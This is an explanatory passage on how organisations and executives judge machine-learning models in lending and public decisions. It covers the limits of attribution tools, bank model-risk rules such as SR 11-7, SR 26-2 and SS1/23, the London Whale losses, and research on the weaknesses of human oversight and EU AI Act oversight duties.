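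All four tools, in their usual forms, change some inputs and keep others fixed. This does little harm if the inputs are unrelated, but a loan's size and its monthly repayment usually rise together. Changing only one of them can create an applicant who borrows £200,000 and repays £50 a month. The model's training data included no one like that, so its prediction is unreliable, and the tool uses many such predictions in its explanation.

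### A test with a known answer

Cickovic and Serafino, who work in the Bank's model review division, measured how much this matters. They created two artificial datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The inputs were independent of each other in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a median correlation of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit and economic data. Because they had written the formula that produced the outcomes, they knew how important each input really was.

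They trained four types of model on each dataset (linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network), applied the four tools and repeated this 500 times. The tools ranked independent inputs in almost exactly the right order. When inputs were correlated, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. In many runs, the tools placed an input that belonged in the top three far down the ranking or outside the top ten.

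The task was also easy, because the outcomes came from a linear formula plus random noise. Real defaults probably depend on combinations of inputs, which are harder to work out.

The test may be unfair to the tools, though, because Cickovic and Serafino compared the rankings with the formula behind the data, which may differ from what each model learned. When two inputs carry similar information, a model can predict well while relying on the wrong one, and a tool that correctly reported this would score lower. The tools may therefore describe models better than the results suggest. But an executive who reads the ranking as a list of what makes customers default would still be misled.

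Rudin objects to such tools on principle. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation can also make the same predictions as the model for different reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history correlate with race and could have produced the same pattern.

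### What people do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it improves someone's judgement. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. All participants saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

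People who saw the two-input formula of a model that priced apartments were better at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it, but they were no better at deciding when to follow it. One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model badly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's wrong price than those who couldn't.

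The likely cause was too much information. When the researchers added a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. This is encouraging for designers of review screens, because a warning about unusual cases is easier to provide than an explanation.

Specialists can misjudge explanations too. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations even when they misunderstood and misused them. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include both Rudin and Wortman Vaughan, cites that study and reports a new survey of 34 researchers and practitioners. About three quarters said explanations had helped at least moderately, but 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not checked whether the explanation matched the model or assumed that it did.

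Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant recent experiment, on fraud detection and other risk work, in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to review cases with a model's score and either no explanation or one of eight versions of SHAP-style attributions. Across 3,735 reviews, no version reliably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by about 50% to 60%. With so few people, the estimates are imprecise, and a modest gain in accuracy remains possible. Still, an organisation that introduces explanations to make its reviewers more careful may instead make them more confident without making them more accurate.

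Both experiments tested how people review individual cases. An executive or specialist who took time to read the apartment formula itself might well notice that it never compares the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms. Evidence on that kind of reading is scarce. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that only 11% of 617 recent machine-learning papers on explanation included any study of users.

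### Explanations as leads to follow up

Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting importance for groups of related inputs, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, instead of for each input separately. If loan size and monthly repayment carry nearly the same information, the way importance is divided between them is almost arbitrary, but their combined importance should be more stable. But grouping inputs takes expert work, and a broad group can hide the input a board most needs to know about, such as a postcode.

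They also recommend what-if testing, changing the inputs to see how the output changes. Bauer and colleagues give the example of Bob, who scores 640 and is refused a loan. His score would exceed 700 if his income rose from 40,000 to 60,000, or if he used 30% of his available credit instead of 85%. Unlike an attribution, these statements are exact, because someone has run the model on the altered application. A bank can still choose which of these statements to show Bob, and may prefer those that put the responsibility on him.

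What-if tests are more useful to an executive when they cover the whole loan book. A lender can recalculate every applicant's monthly repayment at an interest rate of 8% and run the model again. If predicted defaults hardly change, the model isn't taking affordability into account, and anyone who knows lending should worry about what will happen when rates rise. The test can't show how many people would really default, but it can reveal a failure that past results could not, before any borrower misses a payment.

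Attributions are safest when used by validators, the independent specialists who test a model. Bauer and colleagues mention an image model that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a flaw that an explanation tool exposed. A validator can check such a lead by removing the snow and running the model again, so a false lead only wastes time. A result that shows no problem is more dangerous, because an important input can drop out of the top ten. A ranking without postcode is therefore no evidence that the model ignores it.

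### Which understanding helps with which error

| Error | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The model relies on an accident of its data, such as the word "portable" | Reading the model, or an attribution that a what-if test confirms |
| The model leaves out something important | The list of inputs |
| Staff have mistyped a fact about one person | A short scorecard that the person can check |
| The model reacts implausibly to new conditions | What-if tests, or the curves of an additive model |
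| The same kind of applicant now defaults more often | New outcomes |
| The lender has underestimated the cost of a default | A review of the costs |

The list of inputs is the easiest of these to learn and probably the most neglected. Rudin reports that COMPAS's inputs don't include the seriousness of the current crime, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who did know could allow for it without understanding anything else about the model.

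Understanding the model hardly helps with the last two errors in the table. Even someone who can recite the prison scorecard can learn only from arrest records whether half of the people who score 1 are really arrested again. Executives can read a model's list of inputs, and its curves if it has them, in an afternoon. What-if tests require someone who can run the model, and attributions require someone who knows how they go wrong.

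## The view that the organisation, not the executive, does the judging

Companies already employ people to make checks that their directors can't make themselves. A finance director doesn't add up the ledgers before signing the accounts. Bookkeepers record each payment, a separate team compares the records with the bank statements, and outside auditors check a sample of the invoices. The director relies on these people having little to gain by hiding a mistake, and on someone listening if they find one.

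Bank supervisors want executives to judge models in much the same way. Before approving a credit model, an executive should find out who tested it, what they found and whether the developers fixed it. An executive doesn't need statistics to ask those questions, but may need some nerve to delay a profitable launch because one of the testers isn't satisfied.

Testing a model is harder than the comparison with accounts suggests. Accounting standards define a correct entry, and an auditor who doubts one can usually ask for the invoice, but no document can confirm that a borrower's risk of default is 12%. Much of what a model's testers conclude is therefore expert opinion, and the organisation has to make sure that the experts are free to give it and that somebody acts on it.

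### Effective challenge

American banks have worked under rules of this kind for longer than most companies have used machine learning. The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known to bankers as SR 11-7, is effective challenge, which depends on incentives, competence and influence.

A developer whose bonus depends on a launch date has little incentive to find faults. The Federal Reserve therefore wanted validators who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in the result. It also suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. Separate reporting lines could help, but the Fed told banks to judge independence by what validators did.

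The managers who use a model also challenge it, and they know the business well. But although they will demand an explanation if they miss a sales target because the model declines too many people, they probably won't if they beat the target because it approves too many. The Federal Reserve warned banks about this asymmetry, and added that users may think a model is safe simply because its results have been good for the bank.

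Competence means knowing both the mathematics and the business. A statistician who has never worked in lending might not notice that the developers trained a model on loans sold by brokers, when the bank plans to use it in branches that attract different customers.

Influence is the easiest of the three for an executive to check. Validators need the authority to challenge developers and a boss senior enough to insist on changes. The Federal Reserve said a bank could show that its validators had influence by pointing to models it had changed because of validation. If a bank's validators reviewed 60 models last year and their reviews led to no changes, either the developers are very good or the validators have no real influence.

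### One credit model, from inventory to audit

For the lender whose model flags 1,350 of its 10,000 applicants, the process begins with an inventory of all the lender's models. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has rules similar to America's in *Model risk management principles for banks*, which bankers call SS1/23. Each entry should give the model's purpose, its known weaknesses, the validators' findings and the date of the next validation. It should also give the model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data the developers used to build it. If they used loans made when interest rates were between 1% and 5%, a rate of 7% is outside the boundaries, and the lender should assume the model has become riskier.

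The inventory also records which models depend on one another. The lender may use the same default estimates to decide whom to approve, what to charge them and how much money to set aside for losses, so an error in them would affect all three decisions.

Next, the lender rates the model by its importance and complexity. A gradient-boosted model that decides every loan application belongs in the top tier, and a model that forecasts calls to the help desk near the bottom. The rating determines how thoroughly and often validators examine the model, so a wrong rating can weaken every later check.

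Validation has three parts. To check conceptual soundness, validators ask why the developers chose these inputs and whether the borrowers in the training data resemble today's applicants. They change the inputs, separately and together, and try extreme values. If a £10 rise in income moves an applicant's predicted risk from 8% to 15%, the model is probably unstable. Validators may also use attribution methods, if they know how these can mislead. They can compare the model with another, such as a credit bureau's score, but the Federal Reserve cautioned banks against taking too much comfort from a close match. Two models trained on similar data may well make the same mistake.

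The second part is outcomes analysis. Suppose the model predicts that 100 of the 8,650 people it passes will default. Even if the model is excellent, the actual number will rarely be exactly 100. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation of that number would be about 10 (the square root of 8,650 × 0.0116 × 0.9884), and it would fall between 80 and 120 in about 95% of years. A year with 115 defaults would then be no reason to rebuild the model, but a year with 150 would be.

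Defaults aren't independent, because a factory closure or a rise in interest rates affects many borrowers at once. The true range is therefore wider, though nobody knows exactly by how much. A manager who wants to keep the model can always argue that 150 defaults were bad luck. This is a good reason to set the limits before the results come in, as the Federal Reserve expected banks to do.

The third part is monitoring, which continues for as long as the lender uses the model and includes reviewing overrides. If loan officers often overrule the model and the borrowers they approve repay, the officers are probably using information that the model lacks, and the developers should find out what it is.

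Approval normally follows the first round of validation and can come with limits. The lender might allow the model to decide only loans of up to £15,000, and only for people with at least two years of credit history, because the training data contained few larger loans or shorter histories. Under the 2011 guidance, a model with significant faults was to be kept out of use or very tightly constrained until the developers had fixed them.

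The lender should also decide in advance what will trigger a new validation. One trigger might be more than 120 defaults in a year. Another might be a rise in the share of applicants flagged, from 13.5% to more than 17%. The lender could see that rise within weeks, long before any new borrower defaulted. It would show that the applicants, the data or the model had changed, though it wouldn't prove that anything was wrong with the model.

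The lender needs a fallback in case the new validation goes badly. It could keep its old scorecard ready and accept lower accuracy for a few months. An executive without a fallback may have to choose between using a model that nobody trusts and not lending at all, and will be tempted to find reasons to trust the model.

Finally, internal auditors check whether validations happened on time, whether the inventory is complete and whether the validators had the skill and independence to find faults. They don't repeat the validators' tests. Banks call this arrangement the three lines of defence: the lending business owns the model and its risks, the risk staff (including validators) control those risks, and the auditors examine the work of both.

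### What remains for the board

The validators can tell a board that the model will probably miss 100 defaulters and turn away about 950 good customers, but not whether that is acceptable. The PRA expects the board to set a model risk appetite that covers, among other things, limits on model use, thresholds for acceptable performance and tolerance for errors. Managers then report to the board on whether the bank's models are within it. Choosing the figures is hard, and the British rules contain no method for doing it.

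The PRA also expects the board to make some of the factual judgement itself. Directors should challenge the outputs of the most important models, and understand what those models can do, the conditions in which they should work and what would happen if they performed badly.

Banks complained during the consultation that some of the board's duties were unrealistic. The PRA replied in its policy statement *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) that boards could delegate much of the work to committees and senior managers. Directors needed "a general understanding of model risk" and the ability to challenge managers on whether the bank was following its own framework.

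These expectations do not fit together well. A director with a general understanding of model risk can ask whether the validators were independent, but would struggle to challenge the output of a particular credit model. In practice, challenging outputs probably falls to a few members of the risk committee who know more about models than their colleagues. A bank without such directors can comply on paper even if nobody on its board can do what the PRA describes.

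Delegation doesn't remove anyone's responsibility. British banks must also name at least one senior manager, most likely the chief risk officer, who remains accountable for the whole framework even after delegating the work.

### American supervisors loosen their guidance

On 17 April 2026 the American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps effective challenge, the model inventory and the three parts of validation, but it removes much of the pressure on banks to use them.

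| | US guidance, 2011 | US guidance, 2026 | UK rules, in effect since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's role in setting limits | Keep model risk within its tolerance | Not specified | Set a model risk appetite, including tolerance for errors |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use | Depends on the model's tier |
| Main audience | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to use their own models for capital requirements |
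| Generative AI and AI agents | Not mentioned | Left out | No specific exclusion |

In 2011 the Federal Reserve wrote that "Board members should ensure that the level of model risk is within their tolerance." The new guidance has no equivalent sentence. It also sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve promises that a bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for not complying. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

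There is a reasonable case for some of this. Good validators are scarce, and if a bank makes them review every minor model once a year, they have less time for the models that could ruin it. The agencies also want banks to judge a validation by its rigour rather than by where the validators sit in the organisation, which is sensible as long as banks don't use it as an excuse to let developers approve their own work.

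It is harder to see what banks gain from the removal of the sentence about boards. Asking directors to decide how much model risk they will tolerate takes little work compared with validating hundreds of models. The change may also weaken validators. A validator who wanted a profitable model withdrawn could once warn colleagues that the supervisors would object. That warning is now less persuasive, so validators depend more on the support of senior managers, who may want to keep the profits.

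The agencies left generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents out of the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks would normally treat novelty as a reason for closer checks, and the Federal Reserve still expects them to work out their own suitable controls for these systems. The agencies planned to ask banks how they use them, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance applies to other kinds of AI, so it still covers the gradient-boosted credit model in the example.

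Britain moved slightly in the other direction. On 16 April, one day before the American change, the PRA began to expect banks with approved internal models to assess their management of stress-test models against SS1/23 too (*Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026*, 2026).

### What British supervisors found

The stricter rules remain in force, but banks have not followed them. In October 2025, about 17 months after SS1/23 took effect, the PRA discussed AI and machine learning with 21 firms at two meetings. The slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), describe some basic failures.

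Some firms had a policy of rating every machine-learning model as at least medium in complexity, yet listed such models as low in their inventories. The slides don't give the number of firms or the cause. A board that read only the policy would believe its models were getting closer scrutiny than they were. An executive could find the mismatch without technical help by asking for a list of machine-learning models rated low.

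The PRA also warned that ratings can miss risks that build up across models. A bank might use the same technique in 12 countries and rate each model as minor because each country's loan book is small. If the technique has a flaw, all 12 models may fail together.

Firms usually said they monitored important models more often, but most had not put numerical requirements or limits in their policies. Without numerical limits, staff can call almost any decline in performance tolerable. The PRA thought monitoring was too infrequent, and that six months between checks might be too long for models that recalibrate themselves. A model that recalibrates weekly goes through 26 versions in six months. If each version approved 0.5% more applicants than the one before, the last would approve about 13% more than the first, although no single change would have looked important.

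The PRA suggested pre-approved fallback models for sudden failures and, in extreme cases, kill switches. It also pointed out that firms often test models on clean data and then use them on messier data, so the validation report may be too optimistic from the start.

Firms have been fairly positive about SS1/23, and several participants at separate meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025 called it pragmatic. They also said that traditional validation, which emphasises how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Caution among risk staff was slowing the use of AI, and a shortage of expertise was one possible reason. If so, competence may be the condition of effective challenge that banks find hardest to meet.

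### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had model reviewers and written limits and was subject to the new SR 11-7 when it lost at least $6.2 billion on one portfolio in 2012. The portfolio held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default, and belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits. Other traders called one of the office's staff "the London Whale" because his positions were so large. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reconstructs what happened.

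The bank limited the office's risk with a measure called value at risk, or VaR. The version it used estimated the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 the office went over its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Risk managers asked the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, to approve a temporary increase to $140 million. They mentioned that the office would soon have an improved model, which would lower the VaR. Dimon approved the increase.

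The new model came into use at the end of the month, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. They were now well within their limit and could take more risk. During the first quarter the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The new model had passed an independent review. JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before and worked under the trader who had asked for this one. Staff ran the model on a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made price movements look half as large as they were. The reviewers relied heavily on test results the investment office had supplied. They also wanted the office to automate the calculations, which it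 never did.

The office also broke other limits, and Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of its limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012. A different risk model projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, but a senior risk manager in the office dismissed the result as "garbage". The projection came so close to the eventual loss partly by luck, but validators are supposed to find out why two models disagree by that much. When JPMorgan first disclosed the losses, on 10 May 2012, it also announced that it had gone back to the old VaR model.

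None of SR 11-7's three conditions for effective challenge was met. The traders wanted a lower number, an inexperienced developer produced one, and the reviewers couldn't enforce their own requirements. The Senate investigators found that the outside check failed too, because the OCC had received reports of the breaches and not followed them up.

A critic of model governance could argue that the procedures made matters worse, because Dimon might have been more suspicious of the improved model if the bank had had no review group to approve it. Defenders would answer that he needed no mathematics to ask why a model that halved the measured risk had appeared just as the office broke its limit, or how much risk the old model showed for the same positions. They are right, but the procedure didn't produce those questions by itself, so an executive had to think of them.

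### Banks that understated their own risk

The London Whale is only one case, and it became famous because it went so badly. When validators fix a model before it does damage, there is no Senate report. Studies of banks' internal credit models provide broader evidence, but it is not much more encouraging.

The international Basel II rules allowed banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) they needed. A bank that estimates a lower risk of default needs less capital. Under the standard formula for loans to companies, with typical assumptions about losses and maturity, €100 million of loans with a 2% risk of default requires about €9.2 million of capital. If the bank estimates the risk at 1%, it needs about €7.4 million, which frees €1.8 million for uses such as more loans.

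Behn, Haselmann and Vig examined how German banks used this freedom in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016). Germany introduced the rules in 2007, and banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new systems. The banks' models understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than those under the old one, even though they required less capital.

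The financial crisis began soon after the rules took effect, and it could explain why defaults were higher than the models predicted. It doesn't so easily explain why banks charged higher interest rates on loans made under the new system. The higher rates suggest that loan officers knew these borrowers were riskier, but the numbers the banks gave their supervisors don't seem to have reflected this.

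Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the separate risk estimates that American banks made for the same borrower when they lent to it jointly. Differences between the estimates therefore couldn't come from differences between borrowers. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, especially for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves more capital or is harder to dispute. These banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans. Honest differences in method could explain these low estimates only if the banks that most needed them happened to keep choosing the methods that produced them, which seems unlikely.

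The usual defence is that the method was sound and the incentives failed here. These banks wanted low risk estimates because they let the banks hold less capital. An ordinary lender that uses a model to choose its borrowers has the opposite incentive, because it loses its own money if the model understates the risk of default. Validators at such a lender should find it much easier to get their concerns heard.

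This defence is a fair reply to the claim that the studies prove validation is useless. The studies don't compare banks that had strong validators with banks that had weak ones, so they can't show how much worse the estimates would have been without any checks. But the defence is weaker than it seems, because good incentives are part of the method, and the Federal Reserve listed them first among the conditions of effective challenge. Supervisors also had to approve the German models before banks could use them to calculate capital requirements, and the estimates were still too low.

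An ordinary lender's incentives are not always good either. A sales director whose bonus depends on this year's lending may gain from a model that understates defaults, because the losses will come later, when someone else may have the job. An executive can look for these conflicts without reading any code, by asking who would benefit if the model were wrong and whether that person commissioned it, tested it or supplied the test data.

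Some errors hurt almost nobody inside the organisation. A lender's accounts show what defaults cost it, but not the profit it loses or the harm it does by turning away good customers. Validators will therefore hear much more about defaults than about unfair refusals, and will probably spend little time on the refusals unless the board tells them to.

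## The view that human oversight promises more than people can deliver

Lawmakers who worry about unfair refusals often require a person to check the model's decision before it takes effect, a simpler safeguard than a validation team. At the lender in the earlier example, a loan officer would review the 1,350 flagged applications and approve those from good customers.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human oversight mostly fails as a safeguard and that relying on it does harm. He focuses on government, where algorithms advise judges on whom to detain and welfare agencies on whom to help, but notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. He uses "human oversight" to mean case review, in which a person exercises judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result. Whether an executive can judge a model as a whole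 is a separate question.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. Policies allow governments to use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People can't reliably do what this oversight requires.
3. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, without making them safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to be checking.

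Green concludes that lawmakers should stop treating the presence of a reviewer as a reason to permit an algorithm.

For the first premise, he collected 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, 14 emphasise that officials may overrule the machine, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official click "approve". Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people whose scores favoured release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same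 score. On "meaningful" involvement, Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong answers, and others in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out a general problem with human oversight in 1983. Organisations install an automatic system because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly.

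The loan example shows how demanding this is. A default costs the lender ten times as much as a lost customer, so overruling a flag pays only if the applicant's risk of default is below one in 11, or about 9%. The average risk among flagged applicants is 30%, which is why the random audit described earlier cost the lender money. To improve on the model, the officer has to find people who are less than a third as risky as the average flagged applicant. An officer who has seen a letter confirming a new job might manage it, but one who only rereads the facts the model has already used probably won't.

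The premise has a weakness, because whether an override does harm depends partly on how much each kind of error matters. Good customers whom the model flagged would take a different view of which overrides are worth making. Green counts the judges' extra detentions as harmful, but a judge who thinks a crime committed on bail is much worse than a needless month in jail may be reading the evidence correctly and weighing the errors differently. That wouldn't justify the racial gap, because the defendants being compared had the same risk scores.

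Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are an exception. They use an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. A fair summary of the research is therefore that people can catch errors but can't be relied on to do so.

Green supports the third premise with a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges could consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence of a man named Loomis because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that mustn't change any is useless. The court had doubts about the accuracy of COMPAS, but its faith in judges allowed it to approve the tool without resolving them.

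Austria's public employment service benefits similarly from its human reviewers. It promotes its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics object, it calls the algorithm a mere "second opinion".

### The nearest person takes the blame

Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the technology immediately blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

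The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in the officers' position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest human in an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the people who chose it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She had failed at her job, but American investigators also criticised Uber, whose system did too little to make sure she was watching the road. People's attention tends to fade when they monitor a machine that rarely makes an obvious mistake,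 so a company that relies on human monitors should expect lapses.

An executive can create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. Suppose the lender's chief risk officer accepts 950 wrong flags, expecting loan officers to catch them, but the budget allows two minutes per file. The loan officers then have 45 hours to review all 1,350 applications. Their initials are on every bad refusal, and nothing in the file names the executive who set the budget.

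### Proof before use

Green doesn't want to remove the reviewers and let algorithms run alone. He wants the institution to prove its case before it starts.

It would first have to show that an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for individual discretion. A trustworthy algorithm can largely take over a decision that needs little discretion, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot. In the mixed cases, people should decide, and they should use an algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

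If the plan includes human oversight, the agency would also have to show that the oversight works by testing it with members of the public, then with the professionals who will use it, and by monitoring it after launch. Until the tests succeed, everyone should assume the oversight is ineffective. None of the surveyed policies required such a test. Finally, the agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would accept or reject it. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, has reviewed surveillance technology in roughly this way since 2018.

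A company has no electorate, but its board could easily adopt the rule about evidence. If managers say a model's errors are tolerable because staff will catch them, directors can ask what share of errors staff caught in a trial.

The proposal moves the burden from reviewers to institutions, but institutions also misjudge models. German supervisors approved bank models that understated defaults, and JPMorgan's reviewers approved a risk model with a basic spreadsheet error. An agency that badly wants an algorithm may write an equally poor justification for it. Public review should help expose that, although city councillors will usually know less about models than bank supervisors do.

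### What European law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight and requires more than a person's presence. It divides the work between providers and deployers. Roughly, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one. A lender that buys a credit model is a deployer, and one that builds its own is normally both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an annotated copy of the law, contains the full definitions.

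| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Support the development of staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | December 2027 or August 2028 |

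Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to understand what a system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, override or stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found no explanation in its legislative history for why it names only that one.

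Article 26 is the most relevant to executives, because somebody senior has to choose the overseers and give them time and authority. It requires the overseers to be competent but sets no competence requirement for the executive who chooses them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and the literacy duty. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures that support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a specific level. Legislators thought the old duty was too burdensome, especially for small firms. A lender could now probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some of its staff learned little from it.

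The same amendment postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The start date for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives lenders a bad incentive to launch a model in November 2027 and then avoid redesigning it, even though models are prone to drift.

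### When a person's role counts

An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's consent.

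A decision can still fall under the rule even if a person is involved. European data protection authorities have said that oversight must be meaningful and more than a "token gesture", so the reviewer needs the competence and authority to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant information.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Lenders made the final decisions, but the court treated the bureau's score as an automated decision if the lender's answer depended decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply fully with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

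Executives who want to know whether reviewers play a real part can learn more by checking whether they disagree with the machine when it is wrong than by counting how often they disagree. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Officers might have stopped thinking, or the system might usually have been right. Setting a quota for overrides in response would produce more overrides, but judging by the loan figures, most of them would lose money.

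### Why the automation-bias duty is hard to enforce

A regulator who suspects that a lender's officers follow the model too readily can prove very little from a single bad decision, because a careful officer can also agree with a wrong score. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that showing bias usually takes many decisions, and that psychologists normally do it by experiment. Repeating a lender's whole review process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Awareness of automation bias is also a state of mind, and an officer may know about the bias and still suffer from it.

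The regulator must also know what the right decisions would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the test, though picking one more woman would have closed the gap. An overseer who accepts the list may have trusted the machine too much, or may have sensibly decided that a difference of one person doesn't prove the system unfair. EU discrimination law has no fixed percentage for deciding which is true.

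Article 14 also puts the duty to raise awareness on the provider alone, although the provider controls only some of the causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but tiredness, workload and time pressure depend largely on the deployer. A provider could respond by adding a pop-up warning, which busy staff will soon learn to dismiss. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that such a warning shouldn't be enough, because the article requires oversight to be effective, and that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes. Their reading is plausible, but a court can't apply it to a lender before December 2027. Stronger warnings may also lead reviewers to reject correct outputs.

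For now, they expect enforcement to depend on experts who examine the conditions in which reviewers worked. If time stamps show that an officer cleared 60 files in 20 minutes, no experiment is needed to establish that something was wrong. An executive with access to the same log could notice the problem long before a regulator did.

### Whether better design would rescue oversight

The EDPS accepts much of the same evidence but draws a more hopeful conclusion. It lists a dozen common assumptions about oversight that often turn out to be false, including that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case, that reviewers know what to do, that they have the authority to do it, and that a human and a machine together work better than either alone.

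Many of the cases cited for this view involve reviewers who never had a fair chance to correct the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated demands for repayment, staff worked to targets that rewarded issuing more notices. We can learn little from these failures about what advisers with enough time and a supportive manager could have done.

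The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the output, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also suggests having reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's output, or having two people judge a case independently.

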